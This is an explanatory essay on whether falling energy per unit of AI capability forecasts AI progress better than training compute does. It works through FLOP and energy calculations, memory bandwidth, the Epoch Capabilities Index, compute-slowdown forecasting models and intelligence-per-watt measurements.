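# Energy per unit of capability as a leading indicator of AI progress, and what it means for oversight

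## How compute, energy, memory and capability are related

Energy per unit of capability is the energy that an artificial intelligence (AI) system needs to reach a stated level of performance. It usually means the electricity that a trained model uses to complete one task at a fixed score on some test. The figure has been falling fast, partly because chips have improved and partly because researchers keep finding ways to get the same answers with less arithmetic. Some forecasters treat the fall as an early sign of what AI will be able to do next. Training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, is a more common measure, and several laws already impose extra duties on developers based on it.

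### Arithmetic and energy

A large language model consists of parameters, which are billions of numbers, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To produce one token, a computer multiplies each parameter in use by another number and adds the result to a running total. That is one multiplication and one addition, hence two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any given token. Those are the active parameters, and they are the ones to count: a model with 20 billion of them needs roughly 40 billion FLOP per token, however many more it has in reserve. (Long inputs add further arithmetic, which this rule of thumb ignores.)

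Training sets the model's parameters. Computers run the model on a very large body of text, measure how wrong its predictions are, and adjust the parameters to make them less wrong. Measuring the errors and adjusting the parameters roughly triples the arithmetic needed to run the model alone, to about six FLOP per active parameter per token. The training compute for our 20-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would therefore be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. A developer pays for training more or less once, but pays for inference every time somebody asks a question.

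Power, in watts, is the rate of energy use. Energy, in joules, is power multiplied by time, so a 700-watt chip that runs for ten seconds uses 7,000 joules, or just under two watt-hours. Accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of AI; Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. Dividing an accelerator's peak speed, in FLOP per second, by its power draw gives FLOP per joule, because the seconds cancel. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and draws about 700 watts, which gives a peak of about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

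Real jobs fall well short of the peak. The share of the peak that a job achieves is its utilisation, and in inference, memory is the main limit on it.

### Why memory matters

The parameters are stored in memory chips beside the processor, which has to fetch them before it can multiply by them. Its on-chip storage is far too small to keep them all, so it fetches them again for the next token.

Suppose each of the 20 billion parameters takes up two bytes. Generating one token then requires reading 40 billion bytes from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so this takes about 12 milliseconds, while the arithmetic at peak speed would take 0.04 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units do useful work for about a third of one percent of the time.

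Operators reduce this problem by batching: fetching a parameter once and using it for many people's tokens. With 30 users at a time, utilisation in this example rises to about 10%. Batching has limits because each conversation needs its own memory and, in a model that activates different parameters for different tokens, the 30 users will not all need the same ones. The problem is much less severe in training, where the whole text is available in advance and thousands of tokens can share each fetch, whereas a model answering a question produces its tokens one after another.

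Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, therefore often limits inference. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, pointed this out when it added up the bandwidth of all AI chips shipped since 2022. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by FLOP per second. By this broader measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*), so tracking FLOP alone would have missed a good part of the growth.

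### The energy of one task

These quantities fit together in a single identity. The time a job takes is its FLOP divided by the speed the chip really achieves, which is peak speed times utilisation. Multiply that time by the chip's power to get energy, add what the building uses for cooling and power conversion, and the result is:

**energy per task = (tokens per task × FLOP per token) ÷ (FLOP per joule at peak × utilisation) × building overhead**

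Take 1,000 tokens from the 20-billion-parameter model. That is 1,000 × 40 billion, or 4 × 10¹³ FLOP. A chip with a peak of 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule at 10% utilisation delivers 1.4 × 10¹¹ useful FLOP per joule. The division gives about 290 joules, or 0.08 watt-hours. (Building overhead is set at 1 here, meaning none; a data centre with an overhead of 1.2 would use about 340 joules.) Now halve the tokens and double the chip's efficiency:

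| Term | Before | After | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | 1,000 | 500 | Software |
| FLOP per token | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | Software |
| FLOP per joule at peak | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.8 × 10¹² | Hardware |
| Utilisation | 10% | 10% | Both |
| Building overhead | 1 | 1 | Cooling and power supply |
| Energy per task | about 290 J | about 71 J | |

Software and hardware improvements each halve the energy, so together they cut it to a quarter. An outsider who saw only the electricity meter could not tell how much of the reduction came from each.

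The table holds utilisation at 10%, which is generous. If the new chip doubles its arithmetic speed at the same power but reads memory no faster, each fetch still takes 12 milliseconds, so utilisation drops to 5% and the hardware gain disappears. Utilisation belongs in both columns because chip designers can widen the path to memory, and programmers can batch more users or store each parameter in fewer bytes. The identity also assumes that the chip always draws its full rated power. A chip whose arithmetic units are mostly idle draws somewhat less, so the formula overestimates energy when utilisation is low.

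Reducing one of the two software terms can increase the other. A developer can cut FLOP per token by making the model smaller, but a smaller model may need more tokens to get the same answer right. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer, greatly increase the number of tokens per task. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 posted prices for AI services to benchmark scores and found that the price of inference at constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, or roughly by half each year. However, the buyer's price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than tokens got cheaper. Prices include profit margins and the cost of chips, so they do not convert neatly into joules. But energy per task also depends on the number of tokens, so it can stay flat even when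 energy per token falls sharply.

Capability enters the identity through the choice of model, since the formula has no term for it. We fix a score, find a model that reaches it, and put that model's tokens and parameters into the formula. If a smaller model reaches the same score next year, algorithmic efficiency has improved, meaning the same performance takes less computation. This requires a way to tell whether two models perform equally well.

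### Putting capability on a scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. A single benchmark is a poor measure of long-run progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models all score near 100% and the benchmark no longer separates them. Older models would all have scored zero on a benchmark hard enough to separate today's models. Also, two models have often not been tested on any of the same benchmarks.

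The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's answer to this. It borrows a method from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different papers. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is:

**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))**

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI; a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

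Epoch AI's software estimates C, D and α by searching for the values that best reproduce all the observed scores together. Models with results on several benchmarks connect those benchmarks. If one model has scores on tests 1 and 2, and another on tests 2 and 3, then test 2 links all three. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and a model needs at least four scores in the informative range between 10% and 90% to be included. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero, and for a similar reason it has no natural unit. Epoch AI fixes both by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5.

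Only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point gain is the same size anywhere on the scale, though other things of interest may not rise at the same rate. Epoch AI estimated that, when the index came out, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task (in human working time) AI systems can complete.

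The fit uses only benchmark scores and makes no assumptions about release dates, training compute or energy. If capability turns out to track any of these, that relationship was not built into the index.

But it has weaknesses. Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot capture a model's abilities, and that they chose one for simplicity. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark. Perfect scores are also a problem, because a score of 100% is compatible with any sufficiently high capability. Epoch AI therefore trims these scores to 99.9% before fitting, but Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on how the scores are trimmed.

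The spacing between models is probably less reliable than their order. Zhu built a similar capability scale, then removed the benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, where questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models barely changed, with an agreement of 0.998, but the estimated yearly change in price shifted by 0.49 log points. Energy at a fixed score has the same problem because it depends on how far apart the models are as well as on their order.

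In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the index, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI found that the best score to date has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, compared with a trend of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. But a high score doesn't guarantee that a model will be useful in an office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

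### What a leading indicator has to do

A leading indicator is a quantity that changes before the thing being forecast and improves forecasts of it. For example, builders take out building permits months before houses appear, and a forecaster who counts permits does better than one who looks only at past construction.

A quantity can move before the thing it is meant to predict and still be useless as an indicator if other data already provide the same information. Economists check for this by forecasting twice, once with the data they already have and once with the candidate indicator added, and seeing whether the errors shrink.

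Extending the ECI frontier in a straight line after September 2024 would have predicted AI progress quite well, so a new indicator would find it hard to improve on what forecasters already know. Energy per task at a fixed score has meanwhile been falling, but a steadily falling series will correlate closely with a steadily rising one whether or not the two are related. Changes of pace are therefore more informative. Epoch AI's trend line, extended to the week of Fable 5.2's release, reaches about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174, and the model scored at the very top of that range. A useful indicator would have given some sign beforehand of that result, or of the faster rise in scores that began with reasoning models.

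Energy at a fixed score measures catch-up progress, the fall in the energy needed to do what some model can already do. But the indicator is supposed to forecast frontier progress, the rise in the best capability that any model has. Nobody can measure the energy needed for a score until a model has reached it, so any early warning has to come from falling energy use at lower scores.

The question is whether the decline in energy per unit of capability speeds up before growth in frontier capability does, and whether tracking it reduces forecasting errors more than tracking training compute does. Training compute has an initial advantage in timing because a developer has to use it before the model exists.

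## The case that training compute predicts best

Besides pointing to timing, advocates of training compute argue that compute has changed far more than any other input to AI, and that capability follows it closely. The researcher Carl Shulman gave a short version of the argument in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay that argues against basing forecasts on the brain.

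Shulman attributes AI progress to compute, human research effort and time. Compute has grown by many factors of ten, while the labour going into AI has grown by only a few. On plausible ways of dividing the credit, Shulman says, hardware growth accounts for more of the progress than labour growth. Compute also helps indirectly, since researchers with more of it can run more experiments, and some methods are only worth using on large machines. Some apparent software progress is therefore a by-product of better hardware. Shulman would have forecasters use all three inputs but give compute "pride of place".

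Recent growth fits this picture. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5× a year (90% interval: 4× to 6×) since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Staff numbers have grown much more slowly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate of 1.6× a year for OpenAI. At these rates, compute would grow about 3,000-fold in five years and staff about 10-fold.

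Most of the growth in compute came from using more electricity. Epoch AI found that the power draw of frontier training runs grew 2.2× a year, while leading AI chips became about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Runs also became about 1.4× longer each year. Together, the higher power draw and longer runs roughly tripled the energy used per frontier run each year. Multiplying that by the efficiency gain gives compute growth of about 4.3× a year, close to the observed rate.

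Forecasters can anticipate some of this because a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. When OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there were already plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026).

Finally, performance rises smoothly with compute. Researchers call these patterns scaling laws, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes them as surprisingly consistent across several orders of magnitude. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares models from different developers and finds that, at the frontier, higher training compute explains 80–90% of the differences in performance.

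### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues turn this view into a model with the falsifiable prediction that if compute growth slows, capability growth will slow in proportion. They measure capability by METR's time horizon at 50% reliability, the length of task that an AI agent completes half the time. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

The model starts with

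**Y = F(A × C)**

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the algorithms. F can be any smooth function. It follows that

**growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)**

where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon from one percent more training compute.

Something then has to determine how fast A grows. Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute of their own (E), and that good ideas get harder to find. If experimental compute stood still, the growth rate of A would fade towards zero. If experimental compute grows steadily, the two effects settle into a balance within months:

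**growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E**

Here λ measures how much extra experimental compute speeds up discovery, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's research compute, both grow at the same rate, and Y grows at that rate multiplied by γ × (1 + λ/β).

The paper estimates γ at about 0.45 and uses a figure of 0.95 from other work for λ/β, so the multiplier is about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, time horizons double roughly every seven months. If compute only doubles each year, time horizons take about 14 months to double.

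The proportional slowdown depends on γ staying constant. Compute and time horizons have both grown at steady rates, which suggests that γ has been constant, but Whitfill and colleagues also tested this more directly on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They chose these because the models within each family differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. The researchers inferred Qwen's time horizons from benchmark scores and ran Llama on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. If γ is constant, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

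A single slope for training compute explained 90.6% of the variation in the 30 data points, after allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The line flattened somewhat at the highest levels of compute, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text. The largest model may have had too little data for its size, and so used some of its compute inefficiently. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have produced the same training error, and the slope then explained 94.9% of the variation. They don't regard the result as decisive, since the fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families.

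OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending imply that growth will slow from about 2028. Under those projections, an AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, the delays grow, with week-long tasks arriving seven years late rather than two.

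The biggest assumption is that compute, not labour, limits research. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software ever faster without needing more chips. In an appendix version of the model that includes human researchers, halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This small difference is reassuring only if research labour keeps growing at about the rate of OpenAI's headcount. AI agents that do research could make that labour grow much faster.

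The forecast also uses a company's total research compute, meaning experiments plus training, which can move in the opposite direction from the training compute of a single model. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, while its yearly spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Someone who accepts the forecasting model should probably watch the company's total more closely than the size of its latest training run.

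A slowdown in the growth of training compute would be a much better test than anything in the historical data, where compute and time horizons both rise in nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale. One reason to expect a slowdown is that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year, half as fast as frontier training compute, which cannot outpace chip sales forever. Another is that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that frontier runs will reach nine months by around 2027 and that extending them further would make little economic sense. But Epoch AI has also forecast that training compute will grow 4–5× a year through 2030, so a slowdown may not come soon.

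### Old recipes and new ones

A more basic limitation of the test on Llama and Qwen is that it compares models with the same algorithms, so it can only show that scale matters when everything else stays fixed. A forecaster has to predict the performance of the next frontier model, which will have new algorithms, new data and perhaps a new kind of training.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Shulman that steady research effort still produces better algorithms every year, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean slow growth in what labour achieves. Shulman answered that researchers can separate the contributions of hardware and software by running old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware, and that such experiments tend to show that hardware contributes more. Kosoy doubted this and asked whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA, a 1960s program, could compete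 with GPT-3 at any scale.

Such experiments have been done with chess, where whether hardware or software looks more important depends on the target standard of play. In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, compared Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess championship, with a modern program. Modern algorithms would have let a competitor win in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on compute. Modern hardware would have cut the spending by far more than 1,000 times, which makes hardware look much more important. But for the 2015 standard of play, software looks more important, because the old algorithms basically cannot reach it on any amount of hardware.

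Matching the 1995 champion with less compute is catch-up progress, and advancing from the 1995 champion's level to the 2015 champion's is frontier progress. Forecasters mostly care about frontier progress, where Christiano's comparison favours software. Mark Xu, also commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, suggested a way to reconcile this with Shulman's view. In his account, each algorithm keeps improving with more compute only over a certain range, and new algorithms extend that range. As long as people find each new algorithm in time, capability can follow compute smoothly for decades, and compute forecasts it well.

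Comparisons between today's developers also give a mixed picture. The "Secret Sauce" paper's 80–90% applies to the frontier, where compute has grown so much that it swamps other differences. Among smaller models, the same paper finds that some developers get the same performance with up to 61 times less compute than others. And a big run does not guarantee a lead. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

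### Effective compute

Advocates of training compute have a good reply, which is to count better algorithms as if they were additional compute:

**effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date**

This is the A × C in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Suppose a developer trains one model in 2024 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and another in 2026 with 10²⁵ FLOP, and that algorithmic efficiency triples each year in between (a made-up rate). With 2024 as the reference date:

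| Model | Training compute | Efficiency gain | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 2026 | 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9 | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The newer model has three times the effective compute of the older one, so the older methods would have needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. A forecaster looking only at training compute would expect the newer model to be worse.

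I think this reply succeeds, but anyone who makes it has to give up the claim that compute alone predicts best. Whitfill and colleagues' own model implies that algorithmic efficiency rises about 3.5× a year, though the interval is wide, from about 2× to 37×. Multiplying 3.5× by compute growth of 5× a year gives effective compute growth of 17.5× a year, and efficiency accounts for about 44% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

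Developers can count FLOP, but the efficiency gain can't be measured directly. Researchers usually infer it from how much better new models perform than their compute would suggest, so after the fact, some value of the efficiency multiplier will fit almost any result. Ho and colleagues note that in their own model, if compute does less to raise capability, faster efficiency gains have to explain the progress instead. Forecasting scores from effective compute therefore requires an estimate of the efficiency gain that doesn't come from those same scores.

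A single multiplier may be too simple. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses innovations that help more at larger scales. In an invented example, using only some of a model's parameters for each token improves efficiency by 1.1× in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by 4× in a run of 10²⁵. The two factors in the formula are then not independent, because raising compute also raises the efficiency gain. This partly supports Shulman, who counted software gains that depend on hardware as part of the case for compute. It also means an efficiency gain measured in small experiments may not carry over to a frontier run.

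Developers can use a more direct measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first and usually largest stage of training. It reflects both the amount of compute and how well the developer used it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI published its own, but companies rarely share such data.

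### What outsiders know about closed models

Another weakness of training compute as an indicator is that the public does not know it for the models that matter most. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found that no leading model has a directly reported figure, and almost none from the past year has even a rough estimate. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the data behind AI forecasts and found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Compute figures were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems in the audit, including all of those from 2026.

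Estimates of training compute, where they exist, often rest on little information. The usual methods are to multiply parameters by training tokens, as in the previous section, or to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and the utilisation. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI used low and high estimates of 40,000 and 100,000 H100s, running for 90 to 165 days. Utilisation in large training runs is typically 30–50%. The low values together give about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the high values about 7 × 10²⁶, nearly eight times as much. An earlier Epoch AI list gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, which is below that range.

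Epoch AI's *Estimation* sorts its compute figures into three grades, with 90% error bands of 3×, 10× and 31× in either direction. If frontier compute grows 5× a year, an error of 3× equals about eight months of growth, and an error of 31× more than two years.

Outsiders can also all be wrong in the same direction. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, many of them considerably less. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes training-compute estimates, had guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining Claude Opus 4.x and revised this to roughly a quarter of that figure. Part of the revision concerned whether Anthropic had trained with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Chips do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers,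 so the same chips running for the same time can produce very different FLOP counts.

Even full disclosure would leave some disagreement about what to count. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, the small model's training compute arguably includes some of the large model's. In their analysis of compute and capability, Ho and colleagues avoided the question by excluding distilled models, which learn from a stronger model's outputs.

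When a developer reveals too little about its hardware or data, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method is a reasonable way to fill gaps in a database, but its estimates can't serve as evidence that compute predicts benchmark scores, because the method already assumes that it does. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these estimates from any analysis of that relationship, which leaves even fewer closed models to test it on.

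## The case that capability per joule predicts best

A model's training compute is fixed once training ends, but operators can still get more work out of the model by serving more users at once, storing its parameters in fewer bytes, or running it on newer chips. Each of these changes produces more answers from the same electricity, which raises capability per joule. Training a better model can raise it too.

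Researchers who measure capability per joule mostly do so for other purposes, so anyone arguing that it predicts AI progress best has to assemble the case from several sources. The argument is that capability per joule combines gains from chips, software and serving methods in one number, and that electricity supply limits how many chips can run. The ratio would therefore determine how much AI work the available electricity can do. More AI work would lead to more capable AI, since models could spend longer on each problem and developers could run more experiments.

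### Chips, software and serving in one number

Serving methods alone can make a very large difference to energy use. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports tests of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on an Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip. The model used 6,449 joules per query when answering one query at a time and 548 when answering 64 at once. Storing the parameters of the larger Qwen3-14B in 4 bits each instead of 16 cut energy use by a factor of 3.2, but lowered the model's score on a benchmark of graduate-level questions from 54.5% to 49.0%.

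Both changes greatly affect what an operator can offer for a given electricity bill. Neither alters the model's training compute, so a forecaster who tracked only that would miss them.

Such a broad measure can rise almost twelvefold just because an operator has found more customers. A forecaster has to hold the serving method fixed to see whether the technology itself has improved.

### How much work a gigawatt can do

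The next step in the argument is that electricity is scarce. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. AI data centres worldwide had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026) points out that American AI data centres alone could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues. All of American industry used an average of 120 gigawatts in 2025.

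New power supply arrives slowly. The median power plant waited less than 20 months for a grid connection in 2005, and the wait later rose to 55 months (Works in Progress, *Why American data centers can't plug in*). In 2025 PJM, the largest American grid, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand (Works in Progress, *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*). Chip companies behave as if power matters. Jensen Huang said in September 2026 that Nvidia tracks "every single gigawatt of land, power and shell" in the world (The Information, *How Nvidia Is Trying to Solve the Data Center Power Bottleneck*). Microsoft advertises its Maia 200 chip by the tokens it produces per dollar and per watt.

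Suppose a data centre has one gigawatt and cannot get more. Its output is then

**tasks per second = power that reaches the chips ÷ energy per task**

Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, so a one-gigawatt site has about 400 megawatts for them. In the earlier worked example, a 20-billion-parameter model used about 290 joules on a 1,000-token task, and about 71 joules when it did the task in 500 tokens on a chip twice as efficient. The site could therefore complete about 1.4 million tasks per second before these improvements and 5.6 million after them. Without them, the operator would need about three more gigawatts to reach the higher rate.

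Gains can also come from running data centres better. Nvidia claims that as little as 60% of their power goes to AI work and that failures and restarts use another 10% (Cawley, 2026, *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*).

Companies prefer to count tokens, which are easier to measure than capability. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) notes that practitioners questioned the tokens-per-watt claim that led Microsoft's announcement of the Maia 300 chip. Tokens are a poor substitute for capability because a small model produces them using little energy, whether or not they contain the right answer.

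The weakest part of this step is the assumption that power is fixed. Works in Progress attributes the bottleneck to the queue for grid connections and says there is no general shortage of energy. Operators can bypass the queue. For example, xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days. Ostrovsky expects supply to keep up because energy costs little compared with chips, so a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. Epoch AI reports that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which would be unlikely if electricity were a hard limit.

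The claim that capability per joule predicts best is strongest for a single site over a year or two. An operator waiting for a grid connection can increase its output only by using its existing power more efficiently. Over a longer period, the industry can build more power supply, and then the number of chips it can afford matters at least as much.

### From mainframes to personal computers

Advocates also have a historical precedent in Koomey's law, named after Jonathan Koomey, who led the study that documented it. Between 1946 and 2009, the amount of computing a machine could do per unit of electricity doubled about every 1.5 years. That is 42 doublings, or an improvement of about four trillion times. Epoch AI's figure for AI hardware is slower, at 40% a year, or a doubling roughly every two years.

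According to Saad-Falcon and colleagues, these gains moved much of the world's computing from shared mainframes to personal computers. A personal computer only had to do what its owner needed on the power available to a desktop machine, even if a mainframe could outperform it.

Efficiency can forecast this kind of change. Suppose a job runs well on a mainframe but would need 100 times too much power on a desktop machine. If efficiency doubles every 1.5 years, the gap closes in about ten years, and someone who knows the trend can give a rough date well in advance. But the same calculation gives no date for a job that no mainframe can do yet. The precedent shows that computing per watt predicted where existing abilities would spread, which is catch-up progress. It gives advocates much less support on frontier progress than it first appears to.

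### Measuring intelligence per watt

Saad-Falcon and colleagues wanted to know whether AI could make the same move, from data centres to laptops and desktops. They call a model "local" if it has at most 20 billion active parameters, and they define four ratios:

**accuracy per watt = mean accuracy ÷ mean power**

**accuracy per joule = mean accuracy ÷ mean (power × time)**

**perplexity per watt = 1 ÷ (mean perplexity × mean power)**

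**perplexity per joule = 1 ÷ (mean perplexity × mean (power × time))**

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Lower is better, so it goes in the denominator. "Intelligence per watt" in the title is the first of the four ratios.

The study covers more than 20 local models, eight accelerators and about a million queries. Half a million of the queries are real messages to ChatGPT, another half a million are reasoning questions, and 38,500 come from two standard benchmarks. The main results come from running one query at a time. The researchers ran each query ten times and measured the accelerator's power every 50 milliseconds, using software readings that can be wrong by 10–15%.

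For questions with a known answer, accuracy means answering correctly. For chat messages, it means that another language model judged the local model's reply to be at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model from 2025, so "as good as a frontier model" means as good as that particular model.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured progress by pairing one local model with one accelerator for each year. The last column below, which is not in their paper, is the success rate divided by accuracy per watt.

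| Year | Model | Accelerator | Success rate | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 7.92 × 10⁻⁴ | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 1.80 × 10⁻³ | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 4.18 × 10⁻³ | 171 W |

(Choosing the best local model for each query, with perfect hindsight, raises the 2025 success rate to 88.7%.)

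Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute 3.1× of this to better models and 1.7× to better hardware. The 3.1 is the rise in accuracy from 23.2 to 71.3 and includes no measurement of energy. The 1.7 is the fall in power from 293 to 171 watts. Neither factor measures how much the energy needed to reach a fixed score fell, which is what an improvement in energy per unit of capability means.

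The paper does contain something close to a fixed-score comparison. Qwen3-4B, a 2025 model, succeeded on 49.3% of queries, almost the same as Llama-3.1-8B's 48.7% the year before. Its accuracy per watt on the M4 Max was 1.40 × 10⁻³, against 1.80 × 10⁻³ for Llama on the older card. The measurements are noisy enough that this may not be a real decline, but there is no sign of the 2.3-fold gain that the table shows for the same year. (The comparison is in watts, so it leaves open whether energy per query fell.)

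The hardware factor also has problems. Qwen3-32B's results on the M4 Max imply a power draw of about 353 watts, roughly twice that of GPT-OSS-120B on the same chip. If the researchers had chosen Qwen3-32B for 2025, the hardware would seem to have got worse since 2023. The period is also longer than the cards' labelled years suggest, because Nvidia's datasheet for the "2023" card dates from March 2019 and the one for the "2024" card from February 2023. A cleaner test would run the same model on the old and new chips, then different models on the same chip.

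### Why the gain is 5.3× per watt and 18× per joule

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report that accuracy per joule rose 18-fold, a factor of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from hardware. The model factor is the same as for accuracy per watt because it is a ratio of success rates. The hardware factor is larger because energy depends on running time as well as power. If a new chip draws as much power as the old one but finishes in a third of the time, accuracy per watt does not change and accuracy per joule triples.

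Dividing 5.9 by 1.7 would show that queries finished about 3.5 times faster only if both results described the same machines. The 18× gain covers only 16 months, and apparently other hardware. The paper's appendix describes measurements from April 2024 to August 2025 on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and does not mention the M4 Max. The per-watt gain is about 2.3× a year and the per-joule gain about 8.7× a year, which is too wide a gap for a forecaster to treat them as two views of one trend.

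Watts and joules can even disagree about which machine is more efficient. The researchers gave 80 multi-step computer tasks to an AI agent running on a model called MiniMax-M2.5:

| | Apple M4 Max | Eight Nvidia H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| Power | 295 W | 1,151 W |
| Time per task | 22.3 s | 2.0 s |
| Energy per task | 6,580 J | 2,300 J |

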